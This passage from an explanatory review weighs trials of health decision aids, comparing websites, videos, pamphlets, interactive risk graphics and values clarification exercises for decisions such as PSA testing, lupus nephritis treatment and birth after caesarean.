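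The video's advantage in 2003 did not reappear when men used the website as thoroughly as the video, which suggests that the website did worse in 2003 mainly because many men never looked at it. The Australian evidence is thin, though. Each group had about 50 men, and the knowledge test had only five questions, so each answer was worth 20 points out of 100.

Video may also discourage PSA testing more than text does. In the 2003 trial, fewer men had the test after the video. In Australia, the share of men who definitely or probably wanted it was 1.29 times as high with the website as with the video (0.99 to 1.67). In Wales, the group whose website included acted clips had fewer tests than the group with the text alone. But Taylor's website had testimonials, and its users had as many tests as anyone else. The possible effect is worth following up because a vivid scene of a man in hospital could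 change a viewer's decision without improving his understanding of the odds.

### Patients who never open the aid

A person can leave a pamphlet unread, but has to take an extra step to see anything on a website. The share of men who took that step varied widely.

| Where men received the website | How many used it |
|---|---|
| US clinic, 2003 | 53.5% saw everything, 39.5% saw nothing |
| US clinic, 2008 | 86.7% at least clicked the link |
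| US worksites, 2010 | 23% to 59% viewed it |
| Australian volunteers, 2008 | 96% said they had gone through all of it |

Allen's worksite trial randomized whole workplaces, so its participants were not patients who had come to a clinic with the decision in mind. The Australian men had answered an advertisement about prostate cancer, so they were probably unusually willing to read about it.

Low use of a decision aid reduces its average effect. Suppose that seeing the whole of the 2003 website adds 12 points to a man's knowledge score, roughly the average gain from a decision aid in Cochrane's review, and that seeing part of it adds six. Then the 53.5% of men who saw all of it gain 12 points, the 7% who saw part of it gain six, and the 39.5% who saw none of it gain nothing. The average gain across the group is 6.8 points.

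If everybody in the video group watches to the end and also gains 12 points, the video beats the website by 5.2 points, even though the two teach equally well. Baptista and colleagues' pooled gap between video and website was 11.9 points, so on these assumptions low use explains somewhat less than half of it. To explain the whole gap by low use, the content would have to add almost 28 points, which is far more than most aids achieve. But the interval around the pooled gap starts at 4.6 points, so low use could still explain all of it.

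Leaving out the men who didn't read the website gives up the protection of an intention-to-treat analysis. In the 2003 trial, men who saw the whole website had knowledge scores similar to those of the video group. Hoffman and colleagues list knowledge in this trial simply as similar, which fits these men but not the two groups as randomized.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 60% of men are keen and would score 70 without any aid, while the other 40% would score 50. Both aids add 10 points for a man who uses them. Everyone watches the video because the clinic sets aside time for it, but only the keen men open the website.

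| Group | Keen men | Other men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 70 | 50 | 62 |
| Video | 80 | 60 | 72 |
| Website, all men | 80 | 50 | 68 |
| Website, only men who opened it | 80 | – | 80 |

The two aids teach equally well. The website looks four points worse than the video if we compare everyone as randomized. It looks eight points better if we count only the men who opened it, because we are then comparing keen men with a video group that includes both keen men and others.

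A better method compares the randomized groups and then adjusts for use. The website group averaged 68, six points higher than the group with no aid, which averaged 62. Only 60% of the website group opened the site, so we divide six by 0.6 to get 10 points, which is the right answer. This works if receiving the link has no effect on men who never open it, and if nobody in the other group finds the site on their own. Evans and colleagues left Prosdex's name off the paper version so that men couldn't easily look up the website.

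This casts doubt on the reassuring result from 2003. If the men who read the whole website were keener than average, they should have scored higher than the video group, as they do in the example, but their scores only matched the video group's. The website may therefore have taught each reader less than the video did. We can't be sure, because the men who read everything may not have been more knowledgeable to begin with.

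Usage records suggest that men who open a site differ from those who don't. Software tracked 531 American men, apparently most of the website group in Taylor's trial, and 256 of them opened the site. The odds of opening it were 2.37 times as high for white men as for others, 2.13 times as high for men who had been screened before, and 2.58 times as high for men who used the Internet every day. The men who opened the site probably started with different knowledge and intentions from those who didn't.

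The men who logged on used the aid seriously. They logged on 1.3 times on average, and the median log-on lasted 38 minutes, though the page may have been open on an unattended screen for some of that time. The software recorded that 84% used the values clarification exercise and more than half watched each video testimonial. The main problem was that half the men never logged on, and better interactive features would not have reached them.

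The men's own accounts agreed only moderately with the software's records (kappa 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The Australian figure of 96% comes entirely from what men told an interviewer, so the true figure may be lower.

If half of Taylor's website group never opened the site, it is surprising that they knew as much as the booklet group. The website may have taught the men who opened it more than the booklet taught its readers. If every man in the booklet group read it and gained 10 points, the men who opened the website would have needed to gain about 21 points on average for the two groups to match. Alternatively, many booklets may also have gone unread, in which case the two aids may have taught equally well. Researchers can't track booklet reading with software, so they usually have to rely on what people say they read.

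Satisfaction does fit what we would expect from low use. HealthDay reports that after a month, 60.4% of the booklet group were highly satisfied, compared with 52.2% of the website group and 45.5% in usual care. In the website group, 48% of men opened the website. If they were as satisfied as the booklet group, and the rest were as satisfied as men in usual care, 52.7% of the website group would be highly satisfied, close to the observed 52.2%. The match could be a coincidence, especially if many men ignored the booklet too.

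A clinic choosing which aid to send its patients should compare everyone as randomized, because patients who never open a website don't benefit from it. But a designer who wants to know whether interactive features help people understand a decision needs a trial in which both groups actually use their aids. The simplest way to arrange this is to have both groups use them in the same place, with time set aside.

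### Computer aids that contain more than the pamphlet

A trial in lupus nephritis met this condition, and the computer aid did clearly better. Lupus nephritis is kidney inflammation caused by lupus, an immune disease that mostly affects women. Drugs that suppress the immune system can protect the kidneys, but they can also cause serious infection, infertility and harm to an unborn child. Many patients refuse them because they fear these effects and don't recognize the benefits.

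In *Individualized decision aid for diverse women with lupus nephritis (IDEA-WON)*, Singh, Fraenkel and colleagues (2019) randomized 301 women at four US centres to either a standard paper pamphlet about lupus or a decision aid on a tablet, and analysed results from 298. Nearly half of the women were African-American, about a quarter were Hispanic, and 36% had no education beyond high school. The women used the aid or pamphlet at the doctor's office, so the low use that weakened the prostate websites probably doesn't explain the result.

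Decisional conflict fell by 21.8 points on a 100-point scale with the tablet and by 12.7 with the pamphlet. The standard errors that Singh and colleagues report imply a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 15 points for the 9.1-point difference. Afterwards, 22% of the tablet group and 44% of the pamphlet group still scored 25 or more, which the researchers treated as unresolved conflict. By comparison, the pooled difference in conflict between web and print in the prostate trials was less than one point.

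The result for informed choice was weaker. A choice counted as informed if the woman answered at least 75% of 20 factual questions correctly and her willingness to take the drugs matched her values. In the tablet group, 41% of women made an informed choice, compared with 31% in the pamphlet group, a difference that could be due to chance (P = .08).

This outcome depended heavily on how the researchers classified the women's values. In the main analysis, they split the women at the median score and counted the upper half as favouring the drugs and the lower half as opposing them. If most women favoured the drugs, this split would label some who were mildly in favour as opponents, and any of them willing to take the drugs would count as choosing against their values.

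Singh and colleagues had also planned a second analysis, in which a woman counted as favouring the drugs if her statements for them outweighed her statements against. By that measure, 50% of the tablet group and 35% of the pamphlet group made an informed choice (P = .006). This method seems closer to what "in favour" ordinarily means. But the researchers had chosen the other analysis as their primary test, so the trial gives only suggestive evidence that the tablet led to better choices.

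The larger problem is that the two groups received different information. The tablet compared the specific drugs a woman was considering, depending on the phase of her treatment and what she already took. She could also open sections on pregnancy, breastfeeding, fertility and managing side effects. The pamphlet gave general information about lupus and its treatment. A woman deciding between two drugs would probably feel surer after reading about those two drugs, whether on a tablet or on paper.

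The tablet's text had other advantages. Singh and colleagues had fitted it to the reading and number skills of the women they expected to enrol, and had used discussions of similar patients' concerns to decide what to include. They drew on some of the same discussions to write the questions about knowledge and values, so these questions may have suited the tablet's content better than the pamphlet's. The women also knew which aid they had received, and that alone may have lowered the tablet group's conflict scores.

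A clinic that now hands out the pamphlet has good reason to prefer the tablet, but the trial doesn't show that the women benefited from being able to choose links or go back over a section.

Other trials also leave it unclear whether interaction made the difference. *Acceptability and Preliminary Feasibility of an Internet/CD-ROM-Based Education and Decision Program* (Diefenbach, Mohamed and colleagues, 2012) reports a pilot trial that compared an interactive program with printed material in 72 men with early prostate cancer. The men given printed material found the information more confusing. This suggests the program was easier to follow, but clearer writing or explanation could have produced that result just as easily as interaction.

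Hoffman and colleagues describe a trial in which 174 people used one of two websites about bowel cancer screening, either an informational website or a decision aid called Colorectal Web. People who used the decision aid were more likely to name a preferred test straight away, but the groups no longer differed on this after two weeks. More people in the decision aid group went on to have screening. Both groups used a screen, so that can't explain the differences between them. But the websites could have differed in both their information and how users worked through it, and the trial can't separate those effects.

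In these trials, the computer aid did little or no better on knowledge and decisional conflict than an aid with the same text, and its clearest advantage was over an aid with less information. The simplest explanation is that patients benefit from relevant information and that the medium matters much less. But this explanation rests on comparing trials of different diseases, and interactivity could matter more for some decisions than others. The lupus patients had several drugs to compare, and the best comparison depended on each patient's own treatment. The men considering a PSA test were deciding only whether to have it, and a single booklet can fully explain that choice to everyone.

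Researchers could separate the two causes by randomizing patients to four aids instead of two. The table gives invented reductions in decisional conflict for such a trial.

| | Fixed pages | Interactive program |
|---|---|---|
| General information about lupus | 12 points | 13 points |
| Comparison of the drugs she is considering | 20 points | 22 points |

In this example, the specific comparison reduces conflict by eight or nine points more than general information, and interaction adds only one or two. The lupus trial compared the top left and bottom right cells. With these numbers, that comparison would show a gap of about 10 points, almost all of it due to content. The gap would be the same if the top right cell were 20 and the bottom left 14, but most of it would then come from interaction.

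The fixed pages in the bottom row could differ from patient to patient. A nurse could enter a woman's current treatment into a program and print the two pages that apply to her. This would keep the benefit of tailoring but remove the choices she makes on the screen. If the printout worked as well as the tablet, clinics could use the program to select information and give patients pages they can read anywhere.

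*Launching a virtual decision lab* (Hoffman, Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues, 2014) describes a website that researchers could use to run such comparisons. It is for people with knee arthritis who are choosing between surgery and other treatments. Everyone sees a plain-language overview, and those who want more can open links, test themselves on the facts or rate what matters to them. The site is meant to let researchers change one part of the aid at a time and watch how patients reach a decision.

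In a first test with 126 people, users spent an average of 36 minutes on the aid and answered 75% of the knowledge questions correctly. Their average decisional conflict score fell from 31.1 to 19.5. The results were comparable to those of a video and booklet already in use at a clinic, but the researchers did not randomize people between the two, so they couldn't tell whether the interactive parts had helped.

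## Experiments with interactive risk graphics

Researchers can separate the effect of interaction from the effect of content by testing a single graphic instead of a whole decision aid. They give all participants the same facts and change only one feature of how people see or interact with them.

These experiments are less realistic than trials of whole aids. Most recruit healthy volunteers and ask them to imagine a diagnosis. The volunteers have nothing at stake, so they may rush or give up where a patient would carry on. No published study was known to have tested interactive risk graphics inside a real aid as of 2013, according to *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a primer published that year for developers of decision aids.

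An invented decision can have a right answer, unlike the decision about whether to have a PSA test. Suppose two treatments work equally well and one causes fewer side effects of every kind. Anyone who wants to avoid side effects should choose that one, whichever side effect they fear most. Researchers say that the better treatment dominates the other. People who choose the worse one have probably misread or ignored the figures.

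### Filling in an icon array

*Cool but Counterproductive* (Zikmund-Fisher, Dickson and Witteman, 2011) used this kind of decision to test whether handling a graph helps people use the numbers in it. The researchers asked 3,354 American adults to imagine that they had thyroid cancer, a disease few people know much about. The participants chose between two equally effective kinds of radiation, beam therapy and seed therapy. Either could cause fatigue or problems in the mouth and throat.

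The researchers formed six groups by varying two factors. One factor was the risk of mouth and throat problems with beam therapy, which determined whether seed therapy was the better choice.

| Condition | Fatigue: beam / seed | Mouth and throat problems: beam / seed | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | 12% / 11% | 13% / 15% | Depends on the person |
| Mild dominance | 12% / 11% | 15% / 15% | Seed, by a little |
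| Strong dominance | 12% / 11% | 21% / 15% | Seed, plainly |

The experiment also varied the graphic. Everyone saw each risk as a number next to an icon array, a grid of 100 figures or blocks in which the coloured ones stand for the people affected. A 12% risk, for example, appears as 12 coloured blocks among 88 grey ones. Half the participants saw finished arrays. The others saw grey grids and were asked to click or drag to colour in the right number of blocks, while a counter showed the number they had reached. They had to set the first of the two graphs on each page before they could continue, but it didn't have to be correct.

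The researchers expected this work to make people think harder about the risks and choose better. The opposite happened.

| | Finished arrays | Arrays to fill in |
|---|---|---|
| Left the survey at the graphics pages | 3.5% | 23.1% |
| Median time on those pages, for people who continued | 52 seconds | 155 seconds |
| Chose the plainly better treatment, of people who answered | 73.8% | 61.6% |
| Chose the plainly better treatment, of everyone assigned | 64.0% | 41.9% |

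The last two rows come from the strong dominance condition and differ only in how they count people who never answered the question. In the static group, 343 people chose seed therapy, which is 73.8% of the 465 who answered but 64.0% of the 536 assigned to the group. The interactive group lost far more people, so its percentage falls further when missing people count as failures.

The third row shows how well people chose once they had finished the task. The interactive group scored 12 points lower, even though those who persisted with the fill-in task were probably more patient or more comfortable with computers than those who gave up, which should have raised the group's score.

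The fourth row is an intention-to-treat analysis, so it is the better guide for deciding which graphic to show a whole population. But it counts leaving the survey as a wrong choice, and a patient who abandons a graphic still has to choose a treatment. If everyone who left had chosen by tossing a coin, 70.6% of the static group and 57.9% of the interactive group would have chosen seed therapy, a gap of almost 13 points. To match the static group's rate, 160 of the 178 people who left the interactive group would have had to choose correctly.

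Of the 380 people in the interactive group who answered, 243 had filled in all four graphs correctly. Among them, 67.5% chose the better treatment, compared with 51% of those who had made a mistake or skipped a graph. Careful people are likely to do well at both the graphs and the choice, so this difference doesn't establish that doing the task properly helps. Even the people who filled in every graph correctly did no better than the static group as a whole, which included careless people. The 95% confidence interval for that difference, calculated from the counts, runs from 13 points worse to 1 point better.

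The harm appeared only in some comparisons. In the mild dominance condition, the two groups chose seed therapy about equally often. The researchers also asked which treatment had the higher risk of each side effect, and the groups did equally well on fatigue in every condition. On mouth and throat problems, the interactive group did worse only in the trade-off condition (43.8% correct against 51.6%). That difference was no longer clearly significant once the researchers adjusted for numeracy, a person's skill and comfort with numbers.

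In the strong dominance condition, the interactive group knew about as much as the static group (60.4% against 63.7%) but made worse choices. The task seems to have interfered less with learning which risk was higher than with using that knowledge to choose.

### Drawing a bar and searching a grid

Earlier results had been more encouraging. Natter and Berry (2005), in *Effects of active information processing on the understanding of risk information*, told participants about an invented medicine that caused side effects in 2% of people. In one experiment, some participants had to show this risk on a bar chart before answering questions. In another, some had to answer a question that made them reflect on the risk. In both experiments, participants given a task estimated the risk more accurately than those without one.

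It is unclear how much of the bar chart's benefit came from drawing it. Zikmund-Fisher writes that the comparison group looked at a bar chart, but *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* (Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher, 2024) reports that the group only read the number. If the 2024 paper is right, seeing a chart without drawing it might have helped just as much. This doubt doesn't affect the second experiment, which used a question instead of a chart.

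Ancker, Weber and Kukafka (2011), in *Effects of game-like interactive graphics on risk perceptions and decisions*, tested a game-like graphic in which participants clicked on squares in a grid, each hiding a stick figure, until they found a person with the disease. This was meant to let people experience how often something happens instead of reading a percentage. Among the 165 participants, the type of graphic made no difference on average to how large people thought the risk was, how it felt to them, or whether they intended to take preventive action.

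Less numerate people felt more at risk than more numerate people when they used the other graphics, but not when they used the search grid. Two groups can come to feel the same without either judging the risk more accurately, so this result doesn't establish that the search grid helped, although it is sometimes cited as a success for interaction. The result also needs repeating because there were so few participants.

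When people reported their feelings straight after using the grid, those who had searched longer felt more at risk (a correlation of 0.57), even though a long search should suggest that the disease is rare. They may have taken the suspense as a sign of danger.

Luck also plays a large part in a search like this. Suppose five of 100 squares hide an affected person. About 23% of users will find one within five clicks, while 16% will need more than 30. These users experience the same 5% risk very differently, whereas an icon array shows everyone the same five affected people.

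### Icons that move

In a follow-up to the fill-in experiment, Zikmund-Fisher, Witteman and colleagues (2012), in *Animated Graphics for Comparing Two Risks*, tested whether animation could help without asking people to draw anything. They again used a thyroid cancer scenario, but with two kinds of beam therapy, and randomized which one was better. In the earlier experiment the better treatment had always been seed therapy, so a dislike of the name could have affected people's choices. Both treatments now caused fatigue in 11% of patients. One caused mouth and throat problems in 16% and the other in 14%.

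Each of the 4,198 people who finished the survey saw one of ten versions of the icon array. Some versions grouped the coloured icons at the bottom, while others scattered them across the grid to show that nobody can predict who will be affected. In some of the scattered versions, the icons kept shuffling to new positions, automatically or when the user pressed a button, and in some they then settled into a group. The table shows how many people chose the better treatment in seven of the versions.

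| Icon array | More numerate people | Less numerate people |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped, still | 84.8% | 74.3% |
| Grouped, icons appear one at a time | 86.3% | 75.2% |
| Scattered, still | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Scattered, shuffles automatically | 74.2% | 72.3% |
| Scattered, user shuffles | 67.6% | 72.9% |
| Shuffles automatically, then settles | 82.9% | 76.4% |
| User shuffles, then settles | 75.8% | 73.3% |

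No animation did significantly better than the static, grouped array. Scattering the icons, which makes them hard to count, caused much of the poorer performance, and letting them settle partly reversed it. Some versions led to significantly worse choices, but only among more numerate people. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues suggest that numerate people tend to count the icons, and that movement prevents them from doing so.

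The most useful comparison for interactivity is between icons that shuffle automatically and icons that shuffle when the user presses a button. The researchers asked three questions with right answers, about the choice and the two side effects. They reported results separately for more and less numerate people, and for icons that did and did not settle, which makes twelve comparisons. People who had to press the button did worse in eleven of them, so even this very simple interaction appears to have made answers less accurate. However, the researchers didn't test this pattern directly, because they compared each version only with the still, grouped array. The twelve comparisons also aren't independent, because the same people answered all three questions.

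People also enjoyed the still, grouped array more than the one they had to shuffle. On a scale from 0 to 9, more numerate people rated the still array 7.2 and the shuffled one 4.8.

### Displays tested since 2023

A German experiment gives the best recent evidence for interaction. *Vaccination Intention Following Receipt of Vaccine Information Through Interactive Simulation vs Text* (Wegwarth, Mansmann and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,255 adults who had not had a COVID-19 vaccine and were undecided about it. Half received the risks of infection, hospital care, death and side effects as text, and the other half received the same information as an interactive simulation. Afterwards, 32.6% of the simulation group and 18.0% of the text group took a more favourable view of the vaccine's benefits compared with its harms. Fewer people became more willing to have the vaccine, at 19.5% of the simulation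 group and 15.3% of the text group.

These people faced a real decision, which makes the result more persuasive than one from people imagining they had cancer. But the text group had no graphic, so a still picture might have worked as well as the simulation. The researchers also measured attitudes rather than knowledge, so a display that made people overestimate the vaccine's benefits would have produced the same shift as one that helped them understand the figures.

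Stellamanns, Dahal and Schillmoeller (2025), in *Communicating Risks with Interactive Visualisations and Reflective Tasks*, made the missing comparison by presenting the risks of breast cancer screening in a web-based decision aid as text, a still graph or an interactive graphic, with or without tasks meant to prompt reflection. The 338 participants were 30 to 49 years old and would be invited for screening later in life. The interactive graphic improved neither knowledge nor informed choice compared with text or the still graph, and it had slightly harmful effects on some measures. Interviews and think-aloud sessions with seven people showed that the interactive graphic caused problems when it dealt with overdiagnosis, and that people disliked the reflective tasks.

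Another experiment, *Are interactive and tailored data visualizations effective in promoting flu vaccination* (2024), tested dashboards about flu vaccination, with particular attention to older adults. According to a later review, *Advances in Healthcare Human Factors and Informatics*, interactivity did not increase people's intention to be vaccinated or improve their memory of the information, and it could make memory worse, especially among older people. Explanatory text next to the graphic helped people remember more.

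The 2024 review by Ancker and colleagues covers most of the older work. Of 181 studies of graphics for health probabilities, only 24 used animation or interaction, and the reviewers found no strong evidence that either works better than a still graphic. Most of the better results came from experiments like the German one, where the comparison group saw numbers without a picture. Two of the reviewers had designed interactive graphics, including the search grid and the fill-in array, so they had no obvious reason to understate the benefits.

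### Why the results disagree

Zikmund-Fisher suspects that people were so busy working out how to use the fill-in graphs that they had little attention left for the risks. The long times and high dropout fit this explanation. So do the later results for people who made mistakes, since they were probably the ones struggling with the tool. But if learning the tool were the whole problem, people who mastered it should have caught up with the static group, and they didn't clearly do so. The shuffle button also needed almost no learning. Researchers could test the explanation by letting people practise with the tool on an unrelated number before they see the real risks.

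People also learned nothing new from the fill-in task. The page already gave the risk as 12%, and they could drag until the counter showed 12 without considering whether 12% was a lot. But Natter and Berry's bar chart also only repeated a number, and the people who drew it gave better estimates. Tasks that do add information have also failed to improve accuracy. Ancker and colleagues describe two experiments in which people used risk calculators to change their habits on screen and watch their chance of bowel cancer or diabetes change. They judged their risk no more accurately than people who read similar fixed information.

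Low motivation probably increased dropout. The volunteers' only incentive was the chance of a modest prize, and a patient with cancer would be less likely to drop out. Low motivation is a weaker explanation for the poor choices of those who stayed, because the static group was no more motivated. Real patients also had trouble in *A new graphical format to communicate treatment effects to patients*, a web-based trial in which they understood a diagram less well, and more slowly, when its parts appeared step by step. But most of them were probably not facing the treatment decision at the time, so the trial doesn't rule out low motivation as a cause.

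The fill-in graphs had not been tested with outside users, and Zikmund-Fisher accepts that a more intuitive version could have done better. Stellamanns and colleagues did test their aid beforehand and still found no benefit, so poor design can't easily explain all the failures.

Participants also had to do different things with the numbers in each experiment, and this may explain more of the disagreement than any fault in the tools. Natter and Berry's participants had to understand one number, and drawing it made them attend to it. Zikmund-Fisher's participants had to compare four numbers, but colouring in each grid separately directed their attention to one at a time, and the task didn't require them to say which treatment was worse. This would explain why they could often say which risk was higher and still choose badly.

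If this is right, a question should work better than a drawing task. Okan, Garcia-Retamero and colleagues (2015), in *Improving risk understanding across ability levels*, added a reflective question to icon arrays and then told people whether their answer was correct. Understanding improved greatly among both good and poor graph readers. Showing the parts of the array in sequence did not help, and the 2024 review discusses only that part of the experiment. The feedback may matter as much as the question, since the women in the breast cancer experiment also had reflective tasks and gained nothing from them. A decision aid could show the finished array, ask which treatment causes more throat problems, and correct anyone who gets it wrong.

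## Trials of exercises that ask patients to weigh what matters to them

A quiz can correct a patient who misreads a risk, but she still has to decide how much that risk matters to her. Many decision aids leave her to decide this from the description of the options. Others include a values clarification exercise, and some of these calculate which option best fits her answers.

### How the exercises work

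In the simplest exercises, patients rate how much each outcome matters to them, often with a slider. This is quick, but a patient can rate every benefit and harm as very important, which won't help her choose. Other exercises force her to make trade-offs, for example by giving her a fixed number of points to divide among the outcomes, so that giving more to pain relief leaves fewer for avoiding surgery.

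Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, review the whole range of exercises, including two that produce a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how much someone values an outcome. In a time trade-off, a man says how many years of healthy life he would give up to avoid living with a condition. If he expects to live another 20 years and would give up two of them to avoid incontinence, his utility for life with incontinence is 18 ÷ 20, or 0.9. In a standard gamble, he chooses between living with incontinence and a gamble that brings either perfect health or immediate death. The same man could easily accept a risk of death of up to 5% and no more, which would make his utility 0.95 instead of 0.9.

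Adaptive conjoint analysis infers the weight a patient gives to each feature of a treatment from her choices, without asking her to state it. A program shows her a series of choices between invented treatments, picking each new one based on her earlier answers. Suppose treatment A has a 60% chance of relieving her knee pain and a 4% chance of causing an ulcer, while treatment B has a 50% chance of relief and a 1% chance of an ulcer. If she prefers B, she is giving up ten percentage points of relief to avoid three of ulcer risk, so an ulcer must matter to her at least 3.3 times as much as pain relief. The program can then widen the gap in pain relief until she switches to A, which gives an upper limit for the weight.

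Decision analysis also recommends an option. *The DiAMOND trial protocol* (Montgomery, 2004) describes four steps. The researchers draw a tree of the outcomes that could follow from each option, obtain the patient's utility for each outcome (how much the patient values it), and assign each outcome a probability. The program then multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option, and recommends the option with the highest total.

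In an example with invented figures, a man with high blood pressure is deciding whether to take a drug. Over ten years it would lower his chance of a heart attack or stroke from 20% to 15%, but it has a 20% chance of causing lasting tiredness. He marks how bad each outcome would be on a line from 0 to 100, and gives a heart attack or stroke 100. The option with the lower total is better because higher scores mean worse outcomes.

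| His score for tiredness | Total without the drug | Total with the drug | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 × 100 = 20 | 0.15 × 100 + 0.20 × 20 = 19 | Take the drug |
| 30 | 0.20 × 100 = 20 | 0.15 × 100 + 0.20 × 30 = 21 | Don't take it |

If the line is ten centimetres long, moving his mark by one centimetre reverses the advice. A printout that lists only the better option wouldn't show how close the two totals are. It would be more useful to tell him that the totals are equal at a score of 25, so the drug is the better choice if he thinks tiredness is less than a quarter as bad as a heart attack or stroke. He may be able to judge that confidently even if he can't say whether his score is 10 or 20.

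### An exercise added to information

*A factorial randomised controlled trial of decision analysis and an information video* (Montgomery, Fahey and Peters, 2003) tested decision analysis on patients who were deciding whether to take blood pressure drugs. It randomized 217 people in south-west England with newly diagnosed high blood pressure to a decision analysis, a 30-minute video with a leaflet, both, or neither. Patients in the decision analysis spent 45 to 60 minutes at a computer working through standard gambles. The program combined their answers with their risk of heart disease and stroke, and they received a printed sheet advising them to accept or decline the drugs. The table gives the average scores after these sessions, before patients went back to their doctor.

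| Group | Decisional conflict (0–100) | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 44.2 | 60% |
| Video and leaflet | 33.3 | 75% |
| Decision analysis | 28.2 | 71% |
| Both | 27.1 | 75% |

To see what decision analysis adds to good information, we can compare patients who received it along with the video and leaflet to those who received only the video and leaflet. The two groups had the same knowledge. Conflict was 6.2 points lower in the group that also received decision analysis, but that group had started the trial with less conflict. The adjusted results imply that decision analysis lowered conflict by about 16 points in patients who had no video and by only about 3 in patients who had one.

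Montgomery and colleagues suggest that, beyond some point, more information and help may not benefit patients further. They acknowledge that patients may have felt better simply because they spent up to an hour with a researcher.

The exercise had no visible effect on treatment. After three months, doctors had prescribed drugs to 68% of the patients who did the decision analysis and 66% of those who didn't. Patients' treatment agreed with the program's recommendation no more often than chance would predict (kappa −0.06). Kappa can be low when nearly everyone receives the same advice, even if most people follow it, but this result still provides no evidence that the recommendation influenced what patients did.

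### The DiAMOND trial

A woman who has had a caesarean section can plan another one for her next baby or try for a vaginal birth. In the DiAMOND trial, reported in *Two decision aids for mode of delivery among women with previous caesarean*, Montgomery, Emmett and colleagues (2007) randomized 742 women in England and Scotland to an information program, a decision analysis or usual care. Both aid groups used the same medium, a laptop, after brief instructions from a researcher.

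| | Information program | Decision analysis |
|---|---|---|
| What women did | Chose which outcomes to read about | Read about the outcomes and rated each one on a line |
| Probabilities | Shown in numbers and pictures | Hidden inside the decision tree |
| Recommendation | None | Printout naming a preferred option |
| Decisional conflict, compared with usual care | −6.2 (−8.7 to −3.7) | −4.0 (−6.5 to −1.5) |
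| Vaginal births | Similar to usual care | 37%, against 30% in usual care |

Women who received a recommendation felt no surer than women who received information alone, and possibly a little less sure. The information program did better by 2.2 points. Judging from the widths of the two intervals, the true gap lies between about 5 points in its favour and a negligible advantage for decision analysis. Before the trial, Montgomery had set the smallest important difference at 5.25 points, and only the information program reached it. Whybrow and colleagues report that decision analysis also increased the women's knowledge.

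We can't tell from this trial whether the exercise itself helped, because women in the decision analysis group were given a values exercise but not the probabilities that the other group saw. A program with both might have done better than either. The results show that an interactive aid without a values exercise can reduce conflict at least as much as one that calculates an answer. This fits Syrowatka's comparison across trials, in which aids with values clarification did no better than aids without it.

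The decision analysis may have had no effect on vaginal births, since the adjusted odds ratio was 1.42, with an interval from 0.94 to 2.14. How a woman gives birth also doesn't always show what she chose, because a planned vaginal birth can end in an emergency caesarean. The result is often overstated. Witteman and colleagues list the decision analysis as having increased vaginal births, and the trial report suggests that it might substantially affect national caesarean rates.

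### Other trials of the exercises

Frosch's team followed their comparison of a website and a video with a trial of a web-based aid that explained PSA screening and a time trade-off exercise. They assigned 155 men to the aid, 153 to the exercise, 152 to both, and 151 to public websites run by the American Cancer Society and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Baptista and colleagues report that men used the exercise to value the outcomes they might experience with prostate cancer, and that it compared how long and how well they would live with and without screening.

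Witteman and colleagues credit the exercise with higher knowledge and lower decisional conflict. But Hoffman and colleagues report that knowledge was highest with the explanatory aid and lowest with the public websites. Both can be right if the exercise did better than the public websites. However, the knowledge results give a designer who already has a good explanation no reason to think the exercise would add to it. Men's preferences about screening also differed between the groups.

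The 2012 trial by de Achaval's team is similarly ambiguous. It gave 208 people with knee arthritis who were considering knee replacement a booklet, a "videobooklet", or the videobooklet with a conjoint task. Witteman and colleagues summarize the result as lower decisional conflict with the conjoint task, which also demanded more intense thought. This summary doesn't establish that the task lowered conflict more than the videobooklet alone, and people in all three groups may have felt surer after learning about the operation.

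In other trials, adaptive conjoint analysis improved satisfaction and reduced regret among 743 men with early prostate cancer, but did neither among 374 women with abnormal uterine bleeding. In a trial with 87 older people with knee pain, it made them feel more confident and better prepared to take part in the decision.

In DARTS II, a 2007 trial, Thomson's team compared a computerized aid with paper guidelines for decisions about warfarin, which prevents clots and strokes but can cause bleeding. They stopped another arm early. The aid and the guidelines differed in much more than an exercise, so the trial has the same limitation as the lupus trial.

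Few of the trials most relevant to the choice between interactive and static aids were designed to isolate the effect of the exercise. Whybrow and colleagues describe a 2014 American trial in which women who had had a caesarean used either an interactive aid or a paper brochure. Conflict was 3.4 points lower with the interactive aid. The review gives the interval as −8.49 to −1.69, but the upper limit is probably a misprint for +1.69, which would centre the interval on −3.4. If so, the difference could be due to chance. More recently, *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* compared a full AI-enabled decision aid with education alone in 201 patients.

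An exercise can be a conversation with a person rather than a computer program. Witteman and colleagues include a British trial of 894 women with heavy periods, in which some women received information and others also had a structured discussion of what mattered to them. Information alone did not change which treatments women had. Among women who also had the discussion, fewer had the more invasive treatment, satisfaction was higher and costs were lower. This is some of the best evidence that thinking about values can change a real decision.

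### Whether choices match values

To measure values congruence, researchers usually ask patients how much each outcome matters to them, work out which option best fits their answers, and count the patients who chose it. Witteman and colleagues pooled 11 trials that reported this. With an explicit exercise, in which patients have to do something, about four fewer people in 100 made a choice that conflicted with their stated values (interval two to six). Across 14 trials, the exercises also lowered decisional conflict by 0.20 standard deviations (0.11 to 0.29). Both effects are small, though a four-point improvement could be worthwhile if the exercise takes only a few minutes.

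Decision analysis improved congruence more than the other types of exercise did (P = .01). The difference on decisional conflict was borderline (P = .05). The review found no significant advantage for exercises that required trade-offs, or for those that showed patients which option fitted their answers. But exercises that showed patients the fit did somewhat better in the five trials that compared exercises directly, and these direct comparisons are more trustworthy here.

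Much of the evidence on congruence comes from people imagining a decision. In experiments Witteman's team published in 2020, adults imagined they had colon cancer and chose between two operations. The results differed by type of exercise.

| Exercise | People | Choices matched values better? | Decisional conflict lower? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision analysis | 1,731 | Yes | Yes, where measured |
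| Dividing up points | 817 | Yes | Yes |
| Rating scales | 785 | No | Yes |
| Pros and cons | 772 | No | Yes |

People who could actually face the choice gained less in two other trials. A pros-and-cons exercise had no effect on congruence among 201 women considering hormone therapy, and neither did a decision analysis among 407 parents considering a flu vaccine for their child. Witteman and colleagues found no overall difference between real and imagined decisions, but they call for more trials with people making real decisions.

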